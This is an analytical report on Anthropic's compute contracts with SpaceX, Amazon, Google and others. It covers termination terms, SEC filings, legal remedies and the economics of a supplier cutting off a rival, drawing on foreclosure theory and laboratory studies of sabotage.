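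The effect of an exclusive contract on rivals depends on whether it binds the buyer or the supplier. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, which restricted where OpenAI could buy but left Microsoft free to sell to others. A contract that stopped a memory maker from supplying anyone but OpenAI would deny that memory to every other developer. Leasing a whole site has much the same effect without an exclusivity clause. Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, so nobody else can rent compute there, but Anthropic was plainly short of compute, which is enough to explain the lease without a hostile motive.

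OpenAI has twice bought supplies that its competitors might have used. Axios reports in a single line that OpenAI "scooped up capacity originally intended for Musk" in 2024, with little explanation of why. In July 2024, Musk's company ended talks with Oracle over a server deal reportedly worth $10 billion, and Musk said that the company could build its own cluster faster. If this was the capacity Axios meant, OpenAI may simply have taken what Musk had given up.

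The memory agreements were much larger. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the largest makers of memory chips, with a target of 900,000 wafers a month. Wafers are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. The target was roughly 40% of world output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to estimates at the time. Memory prices then rose sharply, which hurt other buyers, although demand was growing across the industry.

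OpenAI had an obvious use for the memory, because it had announced its ten-gigawatt agreement with Nvidia the month before, and every AI chip needs memory. Showing that OpenAI intended to deprive its rivals would require other evidence, such as a clause forbidding the makers to sell to anyone else, internal messages about starving competitors, or memory that OpenAI stockpiled and refused to resell. Its announcements contain no such evidence. The effect on a competitor that can't get memory is the same whatever OpenAI intended, but only a deliberate attempt to deprive it would break a non-sabotage commitment.

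Idle equipment is weaker evidence of hoarding than it looks. Axios cites a report in The Information that SpaceX was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though it was unclear whether this was due to low demand or inefficient use. Musk rented the chips to another developer, although a suspicious competitor might have concluded that he was keeping them from other developers.

### How much of Anthropic's capacity comes from SpaceX

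Anthropic does not publish its capacity in gigawatts or the share each supplier provides, as Tom's Hardware points out, so any figure for SpaceX's share is an estimate. It can be estimated roughly in two ways, both of which give the share once SpaceX has delivered everything Anthropic has ordered.

The power estimate starts from the original lease, under which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1. At the same price per megawatt, $3.1 billion a month would buy about 750 megawatts. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Amazon's Project Rainier, which runs Claude at sites in three states, needed roughly a gigawatt in October 2025. Google had promised well over a gigawatt by 2026. If Amazon and Google together provide two gigawatts, SpaceX's share of the three suppliers' total is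 27%.

Both inputs are probably too low. The investment firm InterCapital says the original price also covered some capacity at Colossus II, so SpaceX may provide more than 750 megawatts. Amazon and Google have probably expanded their supply since those figures appeared.

SpaceX's share is higher when measured by spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will together cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, and SpaceX's $37 billion is 36% of that. This probably overstates SpaceX's share of the computing, since capacity on short commitments costs more. The estimate also leaves out smaller suppliers.

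A reasonable estimate of SpaceX's share of Anthropic's compute in early 2027 is therefore between a quarter and a third, though it could easily be wrong by ten percentage points. The share should then fall as other suppliers deliver. InterCapital lists up to five gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs, supplied through Broadcom between 2027 and 2031. SpaceX's 750 megawatts would be about 8% of the combined total. But if Anthropic also took the ten extra gigawatts that Musk says it may want, SpaceX would provide more than half.

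Anthropic tells investors in its registration statement that failing to secure enough compute is a significant risk to training and offering its models, according to Infobae. Without a breakdown by supplier, investors cannot calculate the effect of losing a site as large as Colossus 1, but they can make a rough guess from the accounts. Training, research and internal use make up at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending, so if SpaceX withdrew 30% of the total, Anthropic could protect its customers by cutting that work by nearly half.

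Anthropic already moves some chips between training and serving customers every day. Albergotti reports that it uses most of Project Rainier to serve customers, trains on a portion of the chips in the evening, and pauses the training when demand picks up during the day. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic could put customers first in an emergency.

### What Anthropic could fall back on

Having several suppliers reduces the share of capacity that any one of them can take away. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that this gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab. He also distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that is powered, permitted and running. Only running capacity helps in a sudden shortage, and Anthropic has no spare machines while demand for Claude exceeds its supply.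 It would have to move chips from one job to another until a new site opened.

Differences between chips make the move harder. Engineers write low-level programs to run fast on a particular chip, and a program tuned for Nvidia's GPUs will not run unchanged on a TPU or a Trainium chip. They have to rewrite parts of it, divide the model differently to suit the new chip's memory and network, and check that the model's answers have not become worse. One of the 2025 bugs came from this sort of work, in the software that translates programs for TPUs.

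Anthropic has already done much of this work. Its software for distributing work across chip types took "years of significant investment" to build, according to the filing passages that Forlini quotes. SpaceX provides Nvidia GPUs, the easiest chips to replace with the same type. Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda have contracts to supply them, so Anthropic could move work from Colossus to those companies without rewriting much code. It would have more trouble leaving Google or Amazon, because almost nobody else offers their chips in large quantities.

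Under its Anthropic Direct plan, Anthropic has separate agreements for the buildings and the chips inside them, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* explains. A landlord could still harm Anthropic by refusing access or cutting the power, but would not control the chips and, more importantly, would usually have no competing model to promote.

Under the plan, Anthropic would still depend on Google for future TPUs and, indirectly, for some of the financing. According to Epoch AI, five companies have issued about $15.2 billion in loans to build 1.43 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for Anthropic's TPUs, and Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack, the company that rents the sites, stops paying. Google would have less day-to-day control over these sites than it has over its own cloud.

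Amazon and Google would also lose money as shareholders if they harmed Anthropic. If a cut-off reduced the $965 billion valuation that InterCapital gave before the share sale by a tenth, Amazon's stake of about 9% would lose roughly $8.7 billion and Google's stake of at least 6.6% would lose $6.4 billion. According to thezvi, both hold non-voting shares, so they benefit from Anthropic's success but can't use those shares to influence where it buys compute.

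A stake of this size should discourage a large, visible cut-off more than small delays, since a week's wait for repairs would hardly affect Anthropic's share price. It also restrains a supplier only while the supplier keeps the shares. Forlini lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors in Anthropic but does not mention SpaceX. Unless SpaceX has an unannounced stake, it would lose Anthropic's rent if it ended the lease, but nothing on shares.

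## What the SpaceX and Anthropic contracts guarantee

SpaceX's contracts oblige it to keep Anthropic's machines running until at least April 2027. From January 2027, when the first non-cancellable period ends, either company can end the contracts without giving a reason, on 90 days' notice. The companies have changed the terms since May, and each company's share-offering filings describe the changes.

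### How the terms changed between May and October

SpaceX first published terms on 20 May 2026. According to the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, and either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. In its final prospectus of 12 June, SpaceX added that the payments covered access to about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus and Colossus II, and that neither company could give notice during the first three months.

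Musk called the arrangement a "180 day lease", which is compatible with a contract running to 2029, though Gizmodo thought the two did not quite match. The agreements would expire in May 2029 if neither side ended them, but the shortest they could last is roughly 180 days. The companies signed on 3 May, so the first three months ended on 3 August, and 90 days' notice from then would have ended the service on 1 November, 182 days after signing. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* includes the same calculation.

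Musk wrote that the 90 days' notice came "thereafter", which taken literally means 180 days plus another 90, or service until late January 2027. The prospectus is more reliable than his wording, because SpaceX is legally liable to investors for errors in it. Bloomberg's figure of nearly $45 billion was based on neither side leaving before 2029, while the minimum of six months would have come to $7.5 billion at the full rate, or less with the discount for May and June.

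Anthropic described much larger contracts in its registration statement of 26 October. It had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX since May, and now expected to spend up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything. The non-cancellable period ends in January 2027 for one agreement and in March 2027 for the other. After that, either company may cancel on 90 days' written notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and notes that the 90-day clause survived the changes "with more months in front of it".

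Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice in late October and ended the service in late January. The new terms delay that by two to five months, depending on the agreement, which is a real gain for Anthropic. But most of the $120.5 billion remains conditional. Even if both agreements ran at the full combined rate from the start of December to the end of June, Anthropic would pay $21.7 billion, less than a fifth of the maximum.

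The final end date may also have moved. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic would finish spending the full sum between late July and early December 2029, so either the agreements now run past May 2029 or the companies do not expect to reach the maximum.

### What SpaceX told the SEC

On 29 May, the day after Musk's post about the 180 days, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreement with Anthropic. A company that sells shares to the public must publish some of its important contracts in full. It can usually withhold contracts made in the ordinary course of business, but not a contract on which its business is "substantially dependent".

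SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that its business was not substantially dependent on the agreements. If the agreements ended, they wrote, the capacity "would easily be redeployed" to other customers, because frontier compute was in short supply, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. They also argued that substantial dependence was inconsistent with a contract that either side could end on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", and that SpaceX had negotiated for this exit right partly to have that flexibility. On the same day, Musk wrote on X that the deal might continue at a lower, equal or higher price, or might end, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

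SpaceX was arguing to keep the contracts private, so it had a reason to play down their importance. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, puts SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue at $18.7 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, a single customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX did not name the customer, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it was Anthropic. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Anthropic and Google now provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

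The argument about the exit right is also weaker than it looks, because a company can depend heavily on a customer who is free to leave, and that freedom makes the company's position riskier. The first argument is stronger, at least during a shortage. SpaceX had already told investors that the structure permitted "reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives", as quoted in *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). The letter and the prospectus are good evidence that SpaceX wanted to be able to take the machines back, whatever Musk later promised.

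Investors who bought SpaceX's shares in June could not read this correspondence. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) reports that the SEC released it on 13 July, which was a month after the shares began trading and four days after Musk's promise.

Investors might also hear late about a notice to end the contracts. In July, Cape Fear Advisors expected SpaceX to promptly file a report of any material change to the contracts. By October the monthly price had more than doubled, but SpaceX had not named Anthropic in any filing since its prospectus, and investors learned of the new terms from Anthropic. If SpaceX also treats a termination as ordinary business, Anthropic may again be the first to disclose it publicly.

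### When service could end and what Anthropic would have to replace

The filings give the month in which each non-cancellable period ends but not the day, so the earliest dates service could end can only be given as ranges. Counting from the first day of each month gives early April and the end of May, the dates Cape Fear Advisors uses. Infobae counts from the last day and gets the end of April and the end of June.

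| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 2026 | SpaceX is due to finish delivering Anthropic's capacity |
| 31 December 2026 | Google and SpaceX gain the right to give each other notice |
| January 2027 | Anthropic's first non-cancellable period ends |
| March 2027 | Anthropic's second non-cancellable period ends |
| 31 March 2027 | Earliest end of Google's lease |
| 1 April to 1 May 2027 | Earliest end of Anthropic's first agreement |
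| 30 May to 29 June 2027 | Earliest end of Anthropic's second agreement |
| First half of 2027 | AMD's first gigawatt for Anthropic is due |
| Late 2027 to 2028 | About 401 megawatts from TeraWulf are due |
| 2029 | The SpaceX agreements expire |

These dates assume that neither company can give notice until the initial period is over. That is the natural reading of Anthropic's wording, under which either side may cancel "upon 90 days' advance written notice" following the initial periods. But the wording does not quite rule out giving notice earlier, so that the agreement ends when the initial period does. If a court accepted this second reading, the first agreement could end in January.

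Anthropic has not published how it divides the $3.1 billion between the two agreements, so outsiders can't tell how much compute it would lose in April and how much in June. The total number of GPUs can be estimated from prices. The full monthly fee in the June prospectus works out to about $3,850 per GPU, less than half of what Google pays SpaceX. If the $1.85 billion a month that Anthropic has added since then buys GPUs at Google's price, it will have about 550,000 in all, or about 800,000 at the prospectus price. The lower figure is somewhat more likely because newer chips cost more to rent.

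Replacing that many GPUs in 90 days would be very difficult. Anthropic's usual lead time is 12 to 18 months, though a supplier with a powered site can deliver faster. SpaceX signed its agreement with Google on 5 June and had to deliver about 110,000 GPUs by 30 September, less than four months later. Anthropic would need five to seven leases of that size at once, from suppliers other than SpaceX.

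Some capacity that Anthropic has already ordered would arrive around the time it would need to replace Colossus. AMD announced in July that it would supply up to two gigawatts, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, has leased Anthropic a site for twenty years but will not start delivering capacity until late 2027. Anthropic presumably ordered this capacity to grow, so if it used the capacity to replace Colossus instead, its total computing power would not increase while its competitors expanded.

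Anthropic would also have more than 90 days to prepare, because it has known since October at the latest that SpaceX could give notice in January. A company that started looking for alternatives in late October would have had at least five months before the first agreement could end and seven before the second, though five months is still well short of twelve.

### What Anthropic could enforce in court

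The right to end a contract without a reason, called termination for convenience, is common in technology contracts. ConductAtlas' *Termination for Convenience and Immediate Termination* records such terms on 267 of the 352 platforms it tracks. Anthropic uses the same kind of clause with its own commercial customers, who are entitled to 30 days' notice, compared with the 90 days SpaceX must give Anthropic.

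Termination for cause lets one side end a contract because the other has seriously broken it, usually after a warning and some time to fix the problem. This right normally still applies during a non-cancellable period, so SpaceX could try to end an agreement before January by accusing Anthropic of not paying or of using the machines in ways the contract forbids. If the accusation were false, SpaceX would itself be in breach.

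Cloud contracts also commonly allow the supplier to suspend service immediately over unpaid bills, security threats or illegal use. SpaceX has not filed its Anthropic contracts, and the passages quoted from the two companies' filings cover price, quantity, length and notice but not suspension. A broad suspension clause would be the weakest point in Anthropic's protection, because SpaceX could use it without waiting 90 days. It would also be the easiest way for Musk to act on his exception for harm to humanity.

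If SpaceX broke the contract, Anthropic could claim damages meant to put it in the position it would have been in had SpaceX kept to the contract. If SpaceX switched everything off without notice on 1 July 2027, after both initial periods had ended, a court would usually count only the losses from the next 90 days, because SpaceX could lawfully have ended the service after that. If replacement machines cost 50% more, Anthropic would pay an extra $1.55 billion a month, or about $4.7 billion over the 90 days.

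Anthropic's real losses could be much larger, because customers who left during the shutdown might never return. To recover lost profits, Anthropic would have to prove them with reasonable certainty and show that SpaceX could have foreseen them when it signed the contract. It would also have to take reasonable steps to limit the damage. Many cloud contracts exclude lost profits and cap the supplier's liability at a few months' fees. Under such a cap, SpaceX could calculate the most it would owe Anthropic for an illegal shutdown before deciding whether to go ahead.

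A court order to keep the machines running would help Anthropic more than money damages would. American judges order a company to perform a contract only when damages would be inadequate, and they are reluctant to supervise a complicated service for months. SpaceX would argue that Anthropic's loss could be measured in dollars. Anthropic could cite SpaceX's letter to the SEC, in which SpaceX's lawyers described a shortage of frontier compute, to argue that it couldn't use damages to buy replacement machines. A judge could issue a temporary order within days, but it would protect Anthropic only for as long as the contract did.

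Most American states also read a duty of good faith into every contract, which forbids one side from using its discretion to cheat the other out of what it bargained for. This could help Anthropic if SpaceX deliberately put Anthropic's repairs last. It would probably not help against a notice of termination, because courts seldom use the duty to override a right that the contract grants explicitly. Courts in Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, do not recognise a general duty of good faith in ordinary commercial contracts, so Anthropic's protection could depend heavily on which state's law governs the contract.

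None of these remedies would apply to a planned cut-off. SpaceX would wait until the non-cancellable period had ended, send written notice, keep every machine running for 90 days and then switch them off. It would owe no damages because it had broken no promise in the contract, and a judge could not order it to continue because its obligation would have ended. SpaceX would be within its contractual rights even if it announced that it wanted to win Claude's customers for Grok, although it might still breach competition law.

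### Whether Musk's post could bind SpaceX

Musk's July promise went further than the contract, and American courts sometimes enforce a promise even if the person who made it received nothing in return. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a clear promise if the person who made it should have expected someone else to rely on it, that other person reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The court may limit the award to what the other person lost by relying on the promise.

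Anthropic would have a plausible case on one of these points. Its monthly commitment to SpaceX rose from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion between June and October, and it could argue that it took on part of that increase because Musk had said he would never hurt it badly. As SpaceX's chief executive, Musk could also be expected to speak for the company.

The other elements of promissory estoppel would be much harder to prove. The doctrine requires a clear promise, but Musk's was vague about how much harm was too much, and he did not address it to Anthropic. SpaceX would argue that a company with experienced lawyers does not commit billions of dollars because of a social media post, especially when its written contract gives the other side the right to leave. Courts generally do not use promissory estoppel to change the terms of a valid contract on the same subject.

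Large commercial contracts usually contain an entire-agreement clause, which says the written document replaces any earlier statements or promises. They also often require both sides to sign any later change. Anthropic and SpaceX amended their agreements as late as October, three months after Musk's post, and kept the 90-day exit. If the amended agreements contain the usual clauses, neither the July promise nor anything Musk has posted since has contractual force. SpaceX could also point out that Anthropic had a chance to add the promise to the contracts.

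Anthropic may have asked for that and been refused, or it may have preferred to keep its own right to leave. Either way, a court would be unlikely to enforce the post. But if SpaceX shut the machines down without notice and then denied that this would do serious damage, Anthropic's lawyers could use the post as evidence that SpaceX's chief executive had known it would.

### Longer commitments to Amazon and Google

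Anthropic has much less freedom in its largest cloud contracts. Its minimum commitments run until April 2036 with Amazon and July 2033 with Google. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Microsoft's contract is similar, but Anthropic can also cancel the parts covering capacity that Microsoft never delivered.

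Mint's *Explained* describes the Amazon contract as non-cancellable except for a material breach by Amazon. If that is right, Amazon could not lawfully end the contract without cause, whereas SpaceX will be able to end its own contract that way from January. But the press accounts focus on how Anthropic could leave, and Amazon may have rights that they do not mention. Anthropic's promise of a minimum payment also does not by itself oblige Amazon to deliver a particular number of chips by a particular date.

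Amazon and Google have financial rights that SpaceX is not known to have. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more in financing, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion, but it can defer part of this if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion in interest-free loans to Anthropic, and when they fall due it can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Each of these arrangements lets the supplier put financial pressure on Anthropic without cutting off its compute.

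If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic would still owe Amazon and Google the minimums in their longer contracts, but it could leave SpaceX after 90 days. Musk said on 18 November that Anthropic had to consider a worst case in which severe limits on AI left it unable to use its capacity, according to Asianet Newsable. That would be a good reason for Anthropic to want at least one large supplier it can leave.

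A contract with a short notice period can still protect the customer in other ways. Google's lease from SpaceX can also be ended on 90 days' notice after 31 December, but it has explicit terms for late delivery. If SpaceX missed the September deadline and a further month's grace, Google could leave immediately or accept fewer GPUs and pay proportionately less, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Lands Multi-Year Google Cloud Deal*. Under its stricter contract with Nscale, one of its smaller suppliers, Anthropic pays only for capacity it has received and accepted, and can leave if Nscale misses certain delivery or availability targets, Tom's Hardware reports. With a similar clause in the SpaceX agreements, Anthropic would have a remedy for late machines without having to prove that SpaceX had delayed them on purpose.

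### The relationship in late November 2026

Anthropic amended its registration statement on 10 November and left the SpaceX terms unchanged. Infobae reported a week later that no cancellation notice was known. Musk said in his interview on 18 November that Anthropic could leave with three to six months' notice, depending on the contract. The filings are consistent with three months but not six, unless he was counting part of the non-cancellable period.

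Anthropic has not ordered the ten extra gigawatts that Musk says it may want, as IBTimes UK points out, and neither company has announced a price or a delivery date. SpaceX would have to build most of that capacity first. It expected to have between 2.5 and 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and Musk was highly confident that it could add ten more in 2027. Unless it added more than that, supplying Anthropic's extra ten would take all of the year's new capacity and leave none for Grok or Google.

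SpaceX's own AI business is under strain. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* cites a New York Times report that Musk temporarily renamed an internal chat group "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August. He told engineers that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark performance. In November Mike Nicolls, the president of SpaceX's AI division, told employees that the company was falling behind Anthropic, and SpaceX disbanded the 60-person team behind its image and video generator. SpaceX might welcome Anthropic's payments for years, or it might decide that it needs the chips to catch up.

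## When cutting off a rival pays

SpaceX can give Anthropic notice from January 2027 without breaking its contracts, so the decision may depend on money. If Claude's service got worse, some customers would move to Grok, and SpaceX could use the machines for its own models. But SpaceX would lose Anthropic's rent until it found another tenant, and later tenants might want a lower price from a supplier that had already cut off a customer.

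### What a supplier gains and loses

A cut-off pays in the short run if:

(lost sales × diversion ratio × profit margin) + value of own use > (monthly rent × months without rent) + later discount + legal costs

Lost sales are the sales Anthropic would miss because it no longer had the machines. The diversion ratio is the share of those sales that goes to the supplier's own product, and the profit margin is the share of each extra dollar that the supplier keeps after paying to serve the customer. If Claude lost $100 of sales, Grok picked up $10 of them and SpaceX kept half of that $10, SpaceX would gain $5. *Analyzing Vertical Mergers* (2020) identifies high diversion ratios and high margins as the main reasons a supplier might want to raise a competitor's costs.

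The value of own use is the extra profit SpaceX could make by training or running Grok on the machines. SpaceX can't add this profit to rent from a new tenant, because it can't use a machine for Grok while renting it out. The months without rent therefore include any when SpaceX uses the machines for Grok or leaves them idle.

The later discount is the price cut other customers would demand from a supplier they no longer trusted. Legal costs include any damages the supplier has to pay.

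The idea behind the left side of the formula comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). A company that cuts its prices to drive out a competitor loses money first and may never earn it back. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that a company can profit much sooner by raising its competitor's costs. A competitor with higher costs sells less straight away, so the company can sell more or charge more even if the competitor stays in business. In their model, the tactic is profitable if it raises the price the company can charge for its usual output by more than it raises the company's own average cost. For example, if the tactic added $1 to the company's cost per unit and let it charge $3 more, the company would gain $2 per unit without selling more.

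Salop and Scheffman also considered a supplier that competes with its own customers. Such a company may give up profit on the input because it expects to earn more on the final product. If SpaceX cut off Anthropic, it would lose Anthropic's rent and would have to make up for it with sales of Grok. Coate and Kleit, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, accepted the theory but thought its practical uses "extremely limited". They examined two well-known cases and found that the theory fitted the facts of neither.

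Economists have debated whether a supplier gains from foreclosure, which means denying a competitor an input or a market. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) describes an objection from the Chicago School, a group of economists who doubted many antitrust claims. They argued that the only supplier of an input can already collect all the available profit through its price, so it gains nothing by also excluding customers, who may have better products or lower costs than its own subsidiary. By this argument, if Claude makes more money from a chip than Grok does, SpaceX should keep renting the chip to Anthropic at a high price.

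Rey and Tirole reply that the supplier often can't collect the whole profit. Once one customer has paid a high price for scarce access, the supplier is tempted to sell to a second, whose competition reduces what the first can earn. The first customer foresees this and offers less. Suppose the market price is 1 minus the total quantity sold, and nobody has costs. A supplier that could limit total sales would earn 0.25, but one that made secret contracts with two competing customers would earn only about 0.22. It could get back to 0.25 by supplying just one of them.

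This reply works best for a supplier with no competitors. Rey and Tirole find that when customers have a somewhat worse alternative, a supplier with its own subsidiary may prefer to keep selling them a limited amount, because otherwise another supplier would get the business. SpaceX is closer to the second case, since Anthropic rents compute from several other companies.

### A cut-off threat in cable television

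Regulators have used similar calculations to review mergers, and Salop and Culley (2015) list the method as "vertical arithmetic". For example, when the cable company Comcast was taking over NBCU, which owned television channels, the Federal Communications Commission considered what Comcast might gain if NBCU withdrew its channels from competing television providers.

The commission kept its figures confidential, but Rogerson (2020), in *Comment on the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission*, reconstructs them from public data. He estimates that 5% of a competitor's subscribers would have left if it lost the channels, that 13% of those would have switched to Comcast, and that Comcast earned about $43 a month from each subscriber. Comcast would therefore have gained about 28 cents a month for every subscriber the competitor had. NBCU was charging competitors about $1.56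 per subscriber for the channels, so it would have given up more than five times what Comcast gained.

Comcast could still have used the threat to raise its prices. By supplying a competitor, it gave up 28 cents of possible profit per subscriber, in effect an extra cost of making the sale. When the two sides have equal bargaining power, about half of a seller's extra cost ends up in the price they agree on, so Rogerson estimated an increase of 14 cents, or about 9%. A supplier that would lose money by cutting off a competitor may still charge that competitor more.

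### An example with $20 billion of lost sales

These figures are illustrative. Suppose SpaceX ends the whole arrangement while Anthropic is paying $3.1 billion a month, and the machines stand idle for one month. Suppose also that Anthropic loses $20 billion in sales and that SpaceX keeps half of every dollar Grok gains. The example counts SpaceX's own use of the machines, the later discount and legal costs as zero.

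SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion in rent by cutting off the rival. If every sale the rival lost went to Grok, SpaceX would gain $10 billion, so Grok would need to win 31% of those sales for SpaceX to break even. If Grok won only 5%, SpaceX would gain $0.5 billion and be $2.6 billion worse off.

The table gives the break-even diversion ratio for other assumptions about Anthropic's losses and the time SpaceX needs to find a tenant.

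| Months without rent | Anthropic loses $10 billion | Anthropic loses $20 billion | Anthropic loses $40 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Half a month | 31% | 16% | 8% |
| One | 62% | 31% | 16% |
| Two | Cannot break even | 62% | 31% |
| Three | Cannot break even | 93% | 47% |

If SpaceX could immediately rent the machines to someone else at the same price, the prospect of losing Anthropic's rent would not deter it from cutting Anthropic off, and it would profit from any customer Grok gained. A shortage of compute is therefore dangerous for Anthropic in two ways. SpaceX would find a new tenant sooner, and Anthropic would take longer to find new machines and lose more sales in the meantime.

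In a shortage, the new tenant might even pay more. Google's lease costs more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic's did under the June terms. If SpaceX could have re-let all 325,000 of Anthropic's GPUs at Google's price, it would have earned about $1.5 billion more each month. That probably overstates the gain, because Google's chips may be newer and the later amendments may have changed Anthropic's price. Still, SpaceX could have a reason to end the contracts or demand a higher price even if it had no model of its own.

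Owning Grok adds little to SpaceX's bargaining power in this example. If the $20 billion were a year's lost sales, serving Anthropic would cost SpaceX $0.5 billion in profit that Grok might have earned. Rogerson's method would add half of that to a rent of about $37 billion a year, an increase of less than 1%. SpaceX could demand a much larger increase simply because compute was scarce.

The result also depends on how SpaceX ends the service. With 90 days' notice, it could look for a new tenant while Anthropic was still paying, and the machines might never stand idle. Anthropic could use the same 90 days to rent elsewhere, so it would lose fewer sales. An abrupt shutdown would hurt Anthropic more but could make SpaceX liable for damages. If SpaceX had to pay $4.7 billion in damages (the earlier estimate of Anthropic's extra costs over 90 days), the break-even diversion ratio would rise from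 31% to 78%.

The $20 billion figure may be too high for the short run. If Anthropic moved chips from research to serving customers, it would lose few sales at first but release its next models later. SpaceX would then give up rent immediately for an advantage that might not help Grok's sales until the following year.

### Why competitors share the gain

SpaceX alone would bear the losses from a cut-off, but it would share the gains with OpenAI, Google and every other company that Claude's customers might choose. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied this problem in a model of lobbying, where competitors can improve their own performance or damage someone else's. Damage to one competitor helps all the others, so he concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, more attractive when few competitors share the benefit.

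The example above gives an estimate of how few developers there must be for a cutoff to be profitable. Suppose Claude's former customers all keep using AI and divide evenly among the remaining developers. With three developers left, each would win 33% of the lost sales, just above the 31% SpaceX needs. With four, each would win 25%, and SpaceX would lose money.

Customers rarely divide so evenly. A common method is to assume that they switch to the remaining companies in proportion to market share, and then adjust for how similar the products are. In the Comcast case, customers leaving one satellite television company would probably have preferred the other satellite company to cable, so Rogerson halved the diversion ratio that market shares implied. Grok would probably need a similar adjustment. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, describes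 it as overshadowed by the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Paying customers who left one of those models would presumably try another of them before Grok.

Another developer could remove this obstacle by paying SpaceX for the cut-off. If OpenAI expected to win half of the $20 billion at the same margin, it would gain $5 billion. It could cover SpaceX's lost rent and still have $1.9 billion left. The aluminium company Alcoa allegedly did something similar in 1914. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, it made contracts in which electric utilities agreed not to supply power to its competitors.

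There is no sign that anyone has made SpaceX such an offer, and making one would be an obvious target for an antitrust case. A competitor could achieve much the same result less conspicuously by offering a higher rent for the machines Anthropic uses, and would also get the machines.

### Sabotage in laboratory contests

Economists have also tested when people choose to harm a competitor. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so researchers often study sabotage in laboratories, where they can record every choice.

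Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, paid students to prepare letters and envelopes for 30 minutes in groups of eight. Some students earned $1 for each envelope, while others also competed for a $25 bonus for the most productive member of their group. In some sessions the students counted and judged one another's work, which let them hurt a competitor by reporting too little. The bonus increased effort only in sessions without this peer review. When students reviewed one another, those competing for the bonus sabotaged each other more and worked less, apparently because they expected others to cheat them.

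Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, used a more abstract game. Some participants played workers, who chose how much effort to make and how much of their competitors' output to destroy, and paid for both. Others played employers, who set the gap between the winner's and loser's pay. A larger gap led to more effort but also more sabotage. Workers destroyed less when the instructions called destroying output "sabotage" than when the wording was neutral.

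Harbring and Irlenbusch also worked on an experiment in which half the participants learned who had sabotaged them. Sabotage fell when victims could identify the culprit, although some victims then retaliated. This suggests that a supplier would be more reluctant to shut down a competitor's machines openly than to slow repairs, since the competitor would know whom to blame for a shutdown.

The pay gap could matter more for AI. The profit formula counts the customers Grok might win soon, but some executives may believe the first company to build a much more capable model will win most of the market. To them, delaying a competitor by six months might be worth far more than the competitor's lost sales. The third-party problem would remain, because slowing Anthropic wouldn't slow OpenAI or Google.

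These experiments are weak evidence about what a large company would do. The participants were mostly students competing for small sums, and they had no shareholders, lawyers or long-term contracts to consider. Unlike a large compute supplier, they also didn't risk losing billions of dollars in rent by sabotaging a rival. The experiments are more useful for identifying what affects the likelihood of sabotage than for estimating how often a supplier would attempt it.

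### How much SpaceX earns from renting compute

SpaceX has much more rent to lose than it did in the spring. In the second quarter of 2026, cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion of its AI segment's $2.56 billion in revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In the third quarter, the segment's revenue reached $7.6 billion, which Sriram says came mostly from renting out compute. The $5 billion attributed to Anthropic was two-thirds of the segment's revenue. Anthropic's share of SpaceX's total revenue rose from 19.5% in the second quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors, to 34.5% in the third.

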